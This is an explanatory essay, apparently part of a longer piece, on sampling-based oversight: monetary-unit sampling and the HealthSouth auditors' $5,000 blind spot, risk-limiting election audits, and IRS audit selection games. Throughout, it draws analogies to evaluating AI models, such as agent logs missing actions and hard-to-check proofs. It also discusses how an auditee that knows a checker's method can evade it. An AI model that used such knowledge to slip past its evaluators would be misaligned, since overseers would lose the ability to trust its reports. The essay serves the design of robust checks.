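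Suppose the auditee has added $200,000 of false entries to an account that now contains 20,000 entries. The table shows the chance that the auditor examines at least one false entry, depending on how the auditee split the money among them.

| What the auditor examines | One false entry of $200,000 | A thousand false entries of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry of $5,000 or more | 100% | 0% |
| 60 entries drawn at random | 0.3% | 95% |
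| The entries containing 60 dollars drawn at random | 70% | 70% |

An auditee that knows about the cut-off can defeat it by splitting the money into small entries. One that knows the auditor draws entries at random can do the opposite and put all the money into one. Neither trick works against monetary-unit sampling, because 2% of the dollars are false either way and the chance of a hit is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%. (Many auditors take every 166,667th dollar from a random starting point instead of drawing each one separately. The single large entry is then certain to come up, while a thousand scattered entries still leave a chance of about 70%.)

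The sample has a 30% chance of missing the false entries because the auditor chose its size to detect $500,000, and these entries total only $200,000. Detecting $200,000 with 95% confidence would take 150 draws.

Finding one completely false entry in the sample is enough to change the auditor's conclusion. A $200 entry has a 0.12% chance of selection, so under inverse-probability weighting it counts as about $167,000 of misstatement if it is completely false. With no errors in the sample, the 95% upper limit on the misstatement is $500,000, which equals the tolerable amount. With one completely false entry, the limit rises to about $790,000, and the auditor can't accept the account without more work. The PCAOB also expects auditors to consider the implications of fraud they discover more broadly than those of an ordinary error.

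All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry in the sample. If the auditor misses half of them, the chance of detecting the $200,000 falls from 70% to 45%, and the chance of detecting $500,000 falls from 95% to 78%. Doubling the sample would make up for that, but no sample is large enough if the auditee's forgeries fool the auditor every time.

### Amounts recorded too low

Monetary-unit sampling selects items with probability proportional to their recorded amounts, which the audited company supplies. This does little harm when the company overstates an amount, because each false dollar it adds is another dollar the auditor might sample. But understating an item makes the auditor less likely to select it.

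An auditor is less likely to find a debt when the company hides more of it. Suppose a company owes a supplier $300,000. If it records the full debt in the $10 million account, 60 random draws have an 84% chance of hitting it. If it records only $3,000, the chance falls to 1.8%, and if it leaves the debt out, the chance is zero.

An auditor can't find items missing from a company's records by sampling more of those records. The PCAOB recommends sampling from a source that would include the missing items. To find purchases that a company never recorded as debts, the auditor can sample payments the company made after the end of the year. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from shipping documents. Similarly, an evaluator can't find actions missing from an AI agent's log by sampling the log, and would need another record that the agent doesn't write.

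### HealthSouth and the $5,000 threshold

HealthSouth, a healthcare company in Birmingham, Alabama, offered rehabilitation, surgery and diagnostic imaging at about 1,800 locations. American Medical News (2004) reported that a forensic audit later found more than $2.7 billion in false or unsupported entries in its books. By October 2003, 15 former officers had pleaded guilty to federal charges, including everyone who had served as the company's chief financial officer. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, of the accounting fraud.

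The Department of Justice's charges against one of those finance chiefs, *United States of America v. William T. Owens*, describe the method. When earnings fell short of Wall Street's expectations, the accounting staff met to decide which entries to falsify. They knew the auditors questioned additions to property, plant and equipment above a certain size, so they kept the false additions at each facility below that size. They inflated inventories by different amounts at different facilities, because uniform increases might have made the auditors suspicious.

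Michael Vines, who worked in HealthSouth's fixed assets department from 1997 to 2002, confirmed to Congress on 16 October 2003 that the auditors, Ernst & Young, did not look at items under $5,000 (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 1*, 2004). The charges don't give the threshold in dollars. Vines's supervisor had asked for expenses "from $500 to right under $5,000" to be moved into the accounts for long-lived assets. A company deducts an ordinary expense from its profit at once but spreads the cost of an asset over several years, so each move raised the current year's profit.

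Documents that Vines gave the committee show how crude some of the entries were. One recorded a $541.73 bill from a carpet and tile firm as a capital cost for internet software.

By the middle of 2002, according to the prosecutors, HealthSouth had overstated its property, plant and equipment by about $1 billion, roughly a third of the reported total. Recording all of that in entries under $5,000 would have taken more than 200,000 entries. When a congressman asked how the auditors could have overlooked a billion dollars, Vines answered that they looked at individual costs instead of the overall cost.

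Monetary-unit sampling would almost certainly have selected some of the false entries. With a third of the dollars false, even ten random draws have a 98% chance of hitting at least one. The auditors would still have had to recognise it as false, and HealthSouth was prepared to mislead them. Vines testified that when the auditors questioned one asset during the 2001 audit, the supervisor found an invoice for a similar amount, scanned it, altered it and gave them the altered copy. Vines also confirmed that an altered document for an asset in Massachusetts had been used to support a fake asset in Kansas.

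HealthSouth's internal auditors could not have found the false entries, however they sampled. They planned to visit about 100 facilities a year, and their former head, Teresa Sanders, testified that she had no access to the corporate books. An expert who had examined the accounts said at Scrushy's trial that the facilities sent in accurate results and that accountants at headquarters changed them just before the company reported its earnings (Los Angeles Times, *Expert Describes Doctoring of Numbers at HealthSouth*). Even a perfect audit of every facility would only have confirmed the original figures.

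Ernst & Young also received a tip in mid-2002, when Vines, who had left the company, emailed the firm and named three accounts. James Lamphron, the partner in charge of the audit, described the response in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of HealthSouth Part 2* (2004). He told HealthSouth's senior executives, including Owens, about the allegations and gave them a few days to investigate. The auditors then asked the company for a list of the transfers from those accounts in two months of 2001 and tested some of them. The people running the fraud therefore knew what the auditors were looking for and controlled the list the auditors chose from.

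The committee's staff concluded that the auditors had reviewed no items under $5,000 from the business unit Vines was mainly responsible for. Wayne Dunn, the senior manager on the audit, did not know whether that was correct, but pointed out that the email had not mentioned any amounts. Lamphron also questioned whether Vines had uncovered the main fraud, because Owens, after pleading guilty, had indicated through a lawyer that the fraud did not work that way. That is hard to reconcile with the charges against Owens, which describe the same tactic of staying below the auditors' threshold. The tactic is therefore well supported, but the $5,000 figure comes mainly from Vines's testimony.

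The auditors also used size to choose bank accounts. HealthSouth had over 2,600 cash accounts, and Ernst & Young asked banks to confirm about 50 with the largest balances and the most activity. A bank's reply is better evidence than a document from the auditee, since the auditee can't easily alter the reply. But these replies gave no direct evidence about the other 2,550 accounts. Prosecutors later accused Scrushy of inflating the company's cash by about $370 million.

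### Making the audit hard to predict

*International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), requires auditors responding to a risk of fraud to include "an element of unpredictability" in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The stated reason is that people inside a company who know the usual procedures may be better able to conceal fraud. The rule is older than the 2025 revision, which puts it under its own heading. The revised standard and its British version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, apply to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

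The IAASB suggests examining accounts too small to matter on their own, visiting locations unannounced, changing the sampling method and lowering the thresholds for investigating unusual results. Several of these measures could have caused trouble for HealthSouth's accountants, who relied on knowing what the auditors would ignore. Under the same standard, auditors must also test entries made at the end of a reporting period and obtain evidence that the set of entries they choose from is complete.

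It is much less clear how far auditors follow the unpredictability rule. The standard lets them decide how unpredictable to be, so a small change from last year's plan might comply. When the IAASB consulted on the revision, some respondents asked whether every response to a fraud risk would have to include something unpredictable.

The auditing website Ciferi cites a 2025 report by the Dutch regulator that found deficient responses to fraud risk in 17 of 20 audit files at firms that don't audit public-interest entities, such as listed companies and banks, and in 6 of 12 at firms that do. These results suggest that auditors often handle fraud risk poorly, but they are only indirect evidence of how many audits were too predictable, because they cover responses of every kind.

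A secret threshold protects the auditor only until the auditee works it out, and entries of $200 would fall below most thresholds anyway. Random selection works even if the auditee knows the method, and an auditor can add it to an existing cut-off with little extra work. In the account with 20,000 entries, an auditor who examines every entry of $5,000 or more, plus 20 smaller ones chosen at random, has about a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the thousand false entries.

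## Election audits that do not trust the counting machine

A risk-limiting audit checks whether a vote-counting machine reported the right winner. People read randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence for the reported winner or have counted every ballot. Texas held its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026, for a US Senate race. Sixteen other states have similar audits, according to the state's announcement, printed in The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Secretary of State Initiates Two Audits of the Nov. 3 Election* (2026).

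The counting machine corresponds to the target model, its readings of the ballots to the outputs, and the human auditors to the checker. Election auditors try not to rely on anything from the machine without checking it, unlike HealthSouth's auditors, who chose what to check from lists the company supplied.

### The risk limit

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. The limit holds whatever caused the error, including software bugs, broken equipment and deliberate fraud. With a 5% limit, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which then replaces the machine's result. The audit cannot overturn a correct outcome, because only a full hand count can change the winner.

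The "outcome" is who won, not the exact number of votes. An auditor who only has to check who won can often stop after a few hundred ballots.

The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will fail to correct the result when the reported winner actually lost, not the overall chance that the final winner is wrong. If one reported winner in a hundred had actually lost, audits with a 5% limit would leave, on average, at most one wrong winner in 2,000 contests.

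### Ballot polling

Ballot polling uses only the paper ballots and the reported vote shares. The best-known version comes from Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*. For two candidates, a reported winner with 55% of the vote and a 5% risk limit, it works as follows:

1. The auditors set a running score, *T*, to 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random from all those cast and read it by hand.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, they multiply *T* by 1.1, which is twice 0.55.
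4. If it shows a vote for the loser, they multiply *T* by 0.9, which is twice 0.45. A ballot without a valid vote leaves *T* unchanged.
5. If *T* reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, they stop and the result stands. Otherwise they return to step 2.
6. If *T* stays below 20 for too long, officials count every ballot by hand.

The score *T* measures how much more likely the sample would be if the winner had 55% of the vote than if the candidates had tied. After 600 ballots, 330 for the winner and 270 for the loser, *T* is 20.2 and the audit can stop.

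To see why the chance of a mistake is at most 5%, suppose the candidates really tied. Each vote then multiplies *T* by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, so on average *T* stays the same, like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, that chance is even smaller. Because the limit covers the whole audit, the auditors can check *T* after every ballot without raising the chance of a mistake above 5%.

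The average number of ballots is roughly the logarithm of 20 divided by the average change in the logarithm of *T* per ballot. That gives about 600 ballots for a winner with 55%, and about 3,700 for a winner with 52%. The size of the electorate hardly affects these numbers. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues calculated a median expected sample of 307 ballots.

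These averages assume that the reported shares are right. If the machine reports 55% for a candidate who really has 52%, *T* tends to shrink, and in nearly half of all audits it would never reach 20. Officials would then count every ballot even though the reported winner really won. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) fixes this by estimating the winner's share from the ballots already read instead of relying on the reported figure. In some examples, this cuts the sample by a factor of about 100,000. A wrong guess about the vote shares, like a poor surrogate in active testing, requires extra checks but does not weaken the guarantee.

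### Comparing each ballot with the machine's reading

Ballot comparison needs fewer ballots but more data from the machine. Officials need the machine's reading of each ballot and a way to find the paper ballot it describes. The auditors first confirm that the readings add up to the reported totals, then draw ballots at random and compare their own reading of each one with the machine's.

In ballot polling, 45% of the ballots count against a winner with 55%, even if the machine made no mistakes. In ballot comparison, every ballot that the machine read correctly is evidence for the result. Suppose the winner's reported lead is 10% of the ballots. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes, so if the loser really tied or won, the machine must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. At that error rate, 60 random ballots would all match the machine's records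 only about 5% of the time, as the rule of three predicts.

Lindeman and Stark give a slightly more cautious rule, which allows for some mismatches. If the auditors find none, they can stop after 4.8/*m* ballots at a 10% risk limit, where *m* is the winner's lead as a fraction of all ballots cast. At a 5% limit, they can stop after about 6.2/*m*. The table compares the two methods at the 5% limit, assuming every ballot has a valid vote for one of two candidates.

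| Winner's share | Lead | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, no mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 points | 150 | 31 |
| 55% | 10 points | 600 | 62 |
| 52% | 4 points | 3,700 | 155 |
| 51% | 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |

Halving the lead doubles the sample needed for ballot comparison but quadruples it for ballot polling. A mismatch between a paper ballot and the machine's record makes the comparison sample larger. With a 10-point lead, a vote for the loser that the machine recorded for the winner adds about 70 ballots. If the machine recorded no vote on that ballot, the mismatch adds only 14.

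According to Verified Voting, an organisation that promotes election audits, every Colorado county that conducts these audits uses ballot comparison. Georgia's auditors compare hand counts and machine counts of whole batches, which takes far more work. Georgia's audit of 20 contests in November 2026 covered 1,050,204 ballots in 600 batches, with a 5% risk limit. Of the votes checked, 99.98% matched the machine's results (Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026)). Much of that counting probably added little information, since Lindeman and Stark note that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

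### Fixing the results before rolling the dice

A dishonest machine could defeat either method if its software had advance knowledge of which ballots people would read. It could report those correctly and falsify the rest. Someone who could edit the machine's records after the draw could achieve the same by correcting only the sampled ones. Officials prevent both by doing things in a fixed order:

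1. They finish the count and commit to the results, including the individual readings if the audit will compare them.
2. They complete the ballot manifest, an inventory of how many ballots each box or batch contains.
3. They roll dice in public to produce a long number, called the seed.
4. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots, and people fetch and read those ballots.

Anyone who has the seed and the manifest can run the program and check the list. In Colorado's 2025 audit, counties finished counting on 14 November, officials drew the seed in public on 17 November, and counties completed the audit two days later (Colorado Department of State, *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete*, 2025). Texas officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice fifteen days after the election.

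The manifest also has to be independent of the machine, because a ballot missing from it cannot be selected. In a 2018 pilot in Orange County, California, staff weighed every batch of scanned ballots on a precision scale to check the scanner's count. *Orange County, CA Pilot Risk-Limiting Audit* (Singer and McBurnett, 2018) reports that the two counts never differed by more than two sheets in any batch. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) notes that following best practice means handling every ballot in the election, so even an audit that reads 62 ballots can take a lot of work.

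Lindeman and Stark describe a small audit that shows the whole procedure. In November 2011, the machine in Merced County, California, reported a lead of 194 votes in the city's mayoral race. It could not report its reading of individual ballots, so the county scanned all 7,120 of them and a graduate student, Kai Wang, read the images with his own software. His totals had the same winner, leading by 192 votes. The auditors posted his readings online before the audit so anyone could check that they did not change. Each of the four people present then chose two digits of the seed.

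The auditors drew 198 ballots, and their reading matched Wang's on every one. This confirmed his result at a 10% risk limit. It also confirmed the official winner, since the same candidate won both counts. The same sample confirmed a city council contest. Ballot polling would have needed more than 3,500 draws for the mayoral race alone.

### Reading the ballots and protecting the paper

The risk limit holds only if people can read a ballot correctly and the paper record is complete and untampered.

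People make mistakes when they read ballots. The Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists likely reasons why hand and machine readings differed: auditors entered the wrong choice or fetched the wrong ballot, or the voter's marks were hard to interpret. Careless mistakes usually produce a mismatch, which leads to more checking. They would hide a wrong outcome only if auditors often misread ballots in the same direction as the machine, which is unlikely when the task is to see which oval a voter filled in.

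If someone removes, adds or alters ballots before the audit, even a careful audit can confirm a result that the voters did not choose. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check the seals, storage and custody records first. They warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence from such checks.

Joe Oltmann, a podcaster who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, objected to the Texas audit, saying "A dice roll is not an audit" (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). He wanted a hand count of the whole race and publication of every custody record. A full count would add little, because the winner led by 12 points and ballot polling with a 5% risk limit would take only about 400 ballots on average. His demand for the custody records is stronger, because a full hand count of altered ballots would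 also give the wrong winner.

### When a machine marks the ballot

Some voters choose candidates on a screen, and a machine prints the choices on paper, so the paper is not independent of the equipment. If the machine prints a vote for the wrong candidate and the voter doesn't notice, the scanner and the auditors will both read the printed vote correctly, and the audit will find no error.

Stark argues that nobody can assume machine-marked ballots accurately record what voters wanted. If the machine marks a ballot incorrectly, only the voter can catch the mistake, and the voter may not check. A voter who does notice can ask for a new ballot but cannot prove that the machine was at fault.

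Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, argued in *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) that a ballot is most likely to misstate the voter's intent when the voter marks it by hand. He made the argument after an audit of all 1,111,856 ballot images from a runoff election.

Colorado's list does support his point that voters leave unclear marks, but an audit of images can't settle the dispute. It can reveal a mark that the scanner misread, but it can't show that a clearly printed vote is for a candidate the voter didn't choose. Voters' mistakes are also less likely to favour one candidate consistently, whereas a faulty or hacked machine could change thousands of votes in the same direction. Hand-marked ballots are therefore the safer basis for an audit, even if a few are harder to read.

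### Proofs and programs that the checker can't fully follow

An AI developer could copy most of this procedure. Suppose it wants to confirm that fewer than 5% of a model's 10,000 mathematical proofs contain a serious error. It stores the proofs, publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that would reveal any later change, rolls dice, and has mathematicians read 60 proofs at random. If they find no errors, the developer accepts the collection. The model can't influence which proofs they read, and the record is complete. (The result covers only the stored proofs, since the developer can change the model afterwards.)

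Election audits assume that people can read each item correctly, and that assumption fails for proofs. Financial auditors would call the danger of misjudging a proof non-sampling risk, and the 5% limit doesn't include it. If 5% of the proofs are wrong and the mathematicians miss 90% of the errors, they will accept the collection about 74% of the time.

A larger sample helps only if the mathematicians catch some of the errors. If they miss half, checking 120 proofs would restore the 5% limit. A full count settles any doubt in an election, but checking all 10,000 proofs would still leave doubt, because the same mathematicians would miss the same kinds of errors.

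Formal proofs largely avoid the problem. A program can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the theorem means what they intended. Most software has no such proof, and its tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

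## Tax audits and taxpayers who anticipate them

A tax authority can audit only a small share of returns, and taxpayers know it. Before deciding what to report, they can guess how likely an audit is and what it would cost them. The authority's choice of which returns to audit therefore changes how many false ones it receives, unlike an election auditor's choice of ballots, which doesn't change how people voted.

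Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem an inspection game. An inspector decides whether to check, and the other party decides whether to comply, without either knowing the other's choice. If the inspector never checks, the other party cheats. But if the other party never cheats, checking wastes money, so the inspector stops and cheating becomes worthwhile again. The game reaches an equilibrium only when both sides act partly at random. The inspector then checks just often enough that cheating brings no advantage, and the other party cheats just often enough to make checking worth its cost.

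An inspector can do better by committing to a rule in advance. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a lender can learn a borrower's true income only by paying for a check, and the two agree beforehand which reported incomes the lender will check. The result is usually an ordinary loan, in which the lender checks only a borrower who reports too little income to repay in full.

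### Announcing an audit rate

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an auditor who announces the probability of auditing each kind of report before people decide what to report. If several patterns of reporting are stable, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own report, Das and colleagues assume that people settle on the one worst for the auditor.

In their two-type example, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Anyone caught falsely claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the auditor checks a share *p* of the high claims, a false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, while an honest low claim is worth 1. Lying is therefore worth less than honesty once *p* exceeds one quarter. Nobody gains by falsely claiming the lower payment, so the auditor has no reason to check low claims.

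Before payments, the auditor gains 3 from an honest low claim, 4 from an honest high claim and nothing from a false claim. Each audit reduces the auditor's payoff by 1. The table gives the auditor's average payoff per person.

| Share of high claims audited | What people entitled to 1 claim | Auditor's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 25% | either | 0.25 at worst |
| 26% | 1 | 1.87 |
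| 100% | 1 | 1.50 |

The payoff jumps just above 25% and then falls slowly, so an auditor who is unsure of the threshold should err toward a higher audit rate. An agency that judged its auditors by the money they recovered would prefer a rate of 20% to one of 26%, although the payoff at 26% is nine times higher. At 20%, the auditor collects 0.4 per person in penalties, while at 26% every audited claim is honest and the auditor collects nothing.

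The auditor also has to keep its promise to audit. Once everyone has reported honestly, it could save money by skipping the audits, and people who expect it to do so will lie. With the same numbers but no commitment, the result is an inspection game in which the auditor still checks 25% of high claims, one high claim in four is false, and the payoff is 1.33.

When there are more kinds of claim, the auditor has to check larger ones more often. If some people were entitled to a payment of 3, with a penalty of 5 for claiming it falsely, the auditor would have to check 40% of those claims to deter people entitled to 1 from making them. It isn't always worth auditing enough to keep everyone honest. In one of Das and colleagues' simulations, when nearly everyone was entitled to the highest payment, the auditor did best by letting the rest claim it too.

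All of this assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, and Das and colleagues leave imperfect checking to future work. In the example, if the auditor recognises only half of the false claims, the threshold doubles to 50%. If the auditor recognises a quarter or fewer, even checking every claim won't make lying unprofitable. The same calculation applies when a developer penalises a model for false reports in training.

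### When one budget has to cover every claim

An auditor with a fixed budget can't always guarantee a fixed audit rate. Suppose 1,000 people make claims, 500 of them entitled to the high payment and 500 to the low one, and the auditor can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, the auditor can check 40% of the 500 high claims, and lying doesn't pay. If everyone claims the high payment, the same 200 audits cover only 20% of the claims, so a false claim is worth 1.2 and lying does pay. Both patterns are stable, because each person's best choice is to do what the others are doing.

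Das and colleagues prove that a pattern in which everyone claims the highest payment is stable whenever the budget is no larger than

*B* = *n* × (highest payment − next highest payment) / (penalty for falsely claiming the highest)

where *n* is the number of people. In the example this is 1,000 × 1/4 = 250 audits. Keeping everyone honest uses only about 126, so the auditor needs roughly twice as many audits available as it will carry out. With 251 available, it can promise to do 126 if 500 high claims arrive and all 251 if more do. Lying then never pays, however many others lie, and the reserve stays unused.

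That promise keeps the auditor within the budget by adapting to the reports received. Das and colleagues prove that adapting brings no gain if the auditor can instead buy any number of audits at a fixed price each. One person's report barely changes the totals, so each person takes the audit rates as given. Any pattern of reports that is stable under an adaptive rule would therefore be stable if the auditor had announced the resulting rates from the start. An adaptive rule could still help by making bad patterns unstable, but fixed rates slightly above the thresholds already do that.

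The proof requires that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments, and that there are many small claimants, each acting alone. The result doesn't apply to a single company or AI model that produces every item in the pool, because that producer can change the totals by itself.

### A secret score and a random sample

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) conducted about 780,000 risk-selected audits of the 148 million individual returns for 2014, or 0.53%, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). At that rate, audits alone would deter cheating only if the loss when caught were almost 190 times the gain. But the IRS also compares returns with what employers and others report, and it can correct a mismatch without an audit. Audits therefore matter most for income that nobody else reports, such as much small-business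 income.

The IRS selects some returns using the Discriminant Function (DIF) system, which scores a return by how likely an audit is to change the tax significantly. A high score raises the chance of an audit. The IRS keeps its selection rules secret. It shared information about them with members of Elzayn's team, but its policy barred them from publishing details that taxpayers could use to manipulate their chances of being audited.

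Secrecy matters for the DIF formula because the score uses figures that the taxpayer supplies. A taxpayer who knew the formula might keep a false claim and lower the score by changing something else on the return. In Das and colleagues' model, the auditor can announce its audit rates because a claimant can lower the risk of an audit only by making a different claim.

The IRS estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, using random audits from its National Research Program. It put the gap at $441 billion in 2019. The programme draws about 15,000 returns a year, at different rates for different strata, and examiners check them almost line by line. The IRS also uses these audits to train the DIF score. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, says the programme also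 aims to raise public confidence in the fairness of the tax system.

### What a score can't learn from its own choices

Suppose the IRS stopped the random audits and retrained its score only on the returns the score had selected. If the score rated restaurant owners too high, audits would find little and the next version would rate them lower. If it rated landlords too low, nobody would audit them and the mistake would remain. Landlords who noticed could begin hiding rent, and the retrained score would still rate them as safe.

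This is the selective labels problem. The authority learns whether a score was right only for the returns it chose to audit, so it can correct a score that is too high but not one that is too low. The IRS avoids the problem by training DIF on the random audits alone, but this discards some useful information. Henderson and colleagues improved their own predictions by adding results from audits selected in other ways.

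They also tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate how much there was. Using random audits from 2006 to 2014, they built a small replica of the tax system in which the result of every audit was already known. Each year a program chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit, based on 500 values for each return, including every figure the taxpayer had reported. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, predicted how much tax each audit would add. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the program chose at random for the first two years.

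Henderson and colleagues designed a rule called Adaptive Bin Sampling, which works as follows:

1. The model predicts the extra tax from auditing each return.
2. A formula turns the predictions into scores. One setting controls how strongly the rule favours high predictions.
3. The program groups returns with similar scores into strata.
4. It picks a stratum at random, with probability proportional to the average score there, and then draws a return at random from within it.
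5. It repeats the draw until it has used the budget, then applies inverse-probability weighting to estimate the average unpaid tax.

The evaluator can also set a minimum chance for each stratum. The table compares this rule with others over the whole period. Bias and spread are percentages of the true average, and the last column counts audits that changed the tax by less than $200.

| Selection rule and estimate | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
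|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions, model's estimate | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more tax | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

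All five targeted rules found over three times as much tax as random audits, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. Always auditing the highest predictions did at least as well as the other rules, despite the worry about selective labels. Henderson and colleagues suggest that prediction errors and yearly changes in the returns varied the audits enough for this rule to keep learning, but warn that this may not hold in a larger population. The rule's estimate of unpaid tax was off by 16%. Making about a tenth of the audits random cut that bias by more than half.

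Adaptive Bin Sampling is unbiased in theory, but its estimates vary a lot. The better version has a typical error, combining bias and spread, of about 25%, compared with 15% for fully random audits and 10% for the model's estimate with some random audits. An authority that wants the most accurate figure this year might reasonably prefer the model's estimate, despite its bias. Henderson and colleagues reject it because public agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. That guarantee is also valuable if taxpayers change their behaviour, because the model's bias could then grow well beyond 6%, and the authority would need a random sample to notice.

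The experiment couldn't test for such changes. Taxpayers had filed these returns years before the rules existed, so nobody could have responded to the rules. The results are therefore good evidence about combining search and estimation, but no evidence about deterrence.

Another rule, which gave extra priority to returns with uncertain predictions, led to more audits of people with high incomes but didn't find more tax. The model's errors were larger for high incomes, so the rule prioritized those returns because their predictions were noisy.

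### Choosing what the score should predict

An accurate score can still lead to audits of the wrong taxpayers if it predicts the wrong thing. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't record race or use it in selection. The researchers estimated race from names and neighbourhoods and tested their method on voter records from North Carolina.

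Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which pays money to low- and middle-income workers. To see why, the researchers needed to know what audits of unselected returns would have found, so they used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. In the table, "actual" rules use the true amounts, which no authority could know in advance, and "predicted" rules use a model's forecasts.

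| Returns selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not given |
| Total underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Total underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

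Choosing returns by predicted credit overclaims gives audit rates close to the real ones. Government documents also describe the main selection program for these returns as a search for people who don't qualify for credits. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the choice of target caused much of the gap, though the exact IRS rules remain secret.

The two targets lead to audits of different people. The largest credit for a family in 2014 was $6,143, which limits how much anyone could overclaim, but hidden income has no such limit. Some business owners hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and those who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. A score based only on overclaimed credits gives them low priority. Black taxpayers' returns more often contain errors about which children the taxpayer may claim, and those errors lead to large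 overclaims.

Prediction errors widen the gap further. Selecting returns by actual overclaims would produce a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with nearly 2 in practice. One likely reason is that the IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and the records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

Switching the target from overclaimed credits to total underreported tax would raise the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345, because the share of audited returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of those returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other returns that claim the credit. Elzayn and colleagues point out that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. That is a good argument for a larger budget, but with the same budget the IRS could do only about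 a tenth as many of these audits and would probably find less in total.

The cheap audits also produce less reliable verdicts. The IRS conducts most of them by mail and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that people who don't reply may still qualify for the credit. A score trained on these results would therefore partly predict who doesn't reply.

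### More AI and fewer auditors

*IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted 126 AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 reported in 2022. Forty-three of the projects dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in use. Typically, a program gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an employee decides whether to audit.

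The IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026). The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that revenue from audits fell from about $10 billion in the 2024 fiscal year to $6.5 billion in 2025. A better score can help the remaining auditors choose which returns to audit, but they still have to carry out the audits. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might not use a new model for ranking returns because the programme it was meant for might have no staff left to do the audits.

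Fewer audits also mean less data for the scores. IRS officials told GAO that they might not have enough audit results to retrain their models, for example after a change in tax law alters how people behave. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) proposes feeding audit results into the models that select cases. This would provide more data, but unless random audits also continue, the models would learn mostly about the kinds of return they already select.

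Random audits are vulnerable to cuts because they find less money and fall on many honest people. Henderson and colleagues noted in 2022 that the number of random audits was already falling and that the IRS was under pressure to reduce it further. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), which represents taxpayers within the IRS, objects that even fully honest people must spend time and money on these audits as "guinea pigs" for the agency. One proposal at a 1995 congressional hearing on an earlier version of the programme was to compensate these people. Compensation would answer the objection more directly than ending the audits, and it would preserve the information the audits provide.

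The IRS has also tried using AI to choose returns for the National Research Program itself. Weighting can still keep the tax gap estimate unbiased only if the IRS records each return's chance of selection. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the agency had not finished documenting several elements of the models. If the missing details include how the models set those chances, nobody outside the project could check the weights used in the estimate.

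## Audits of a model whose owner can respond

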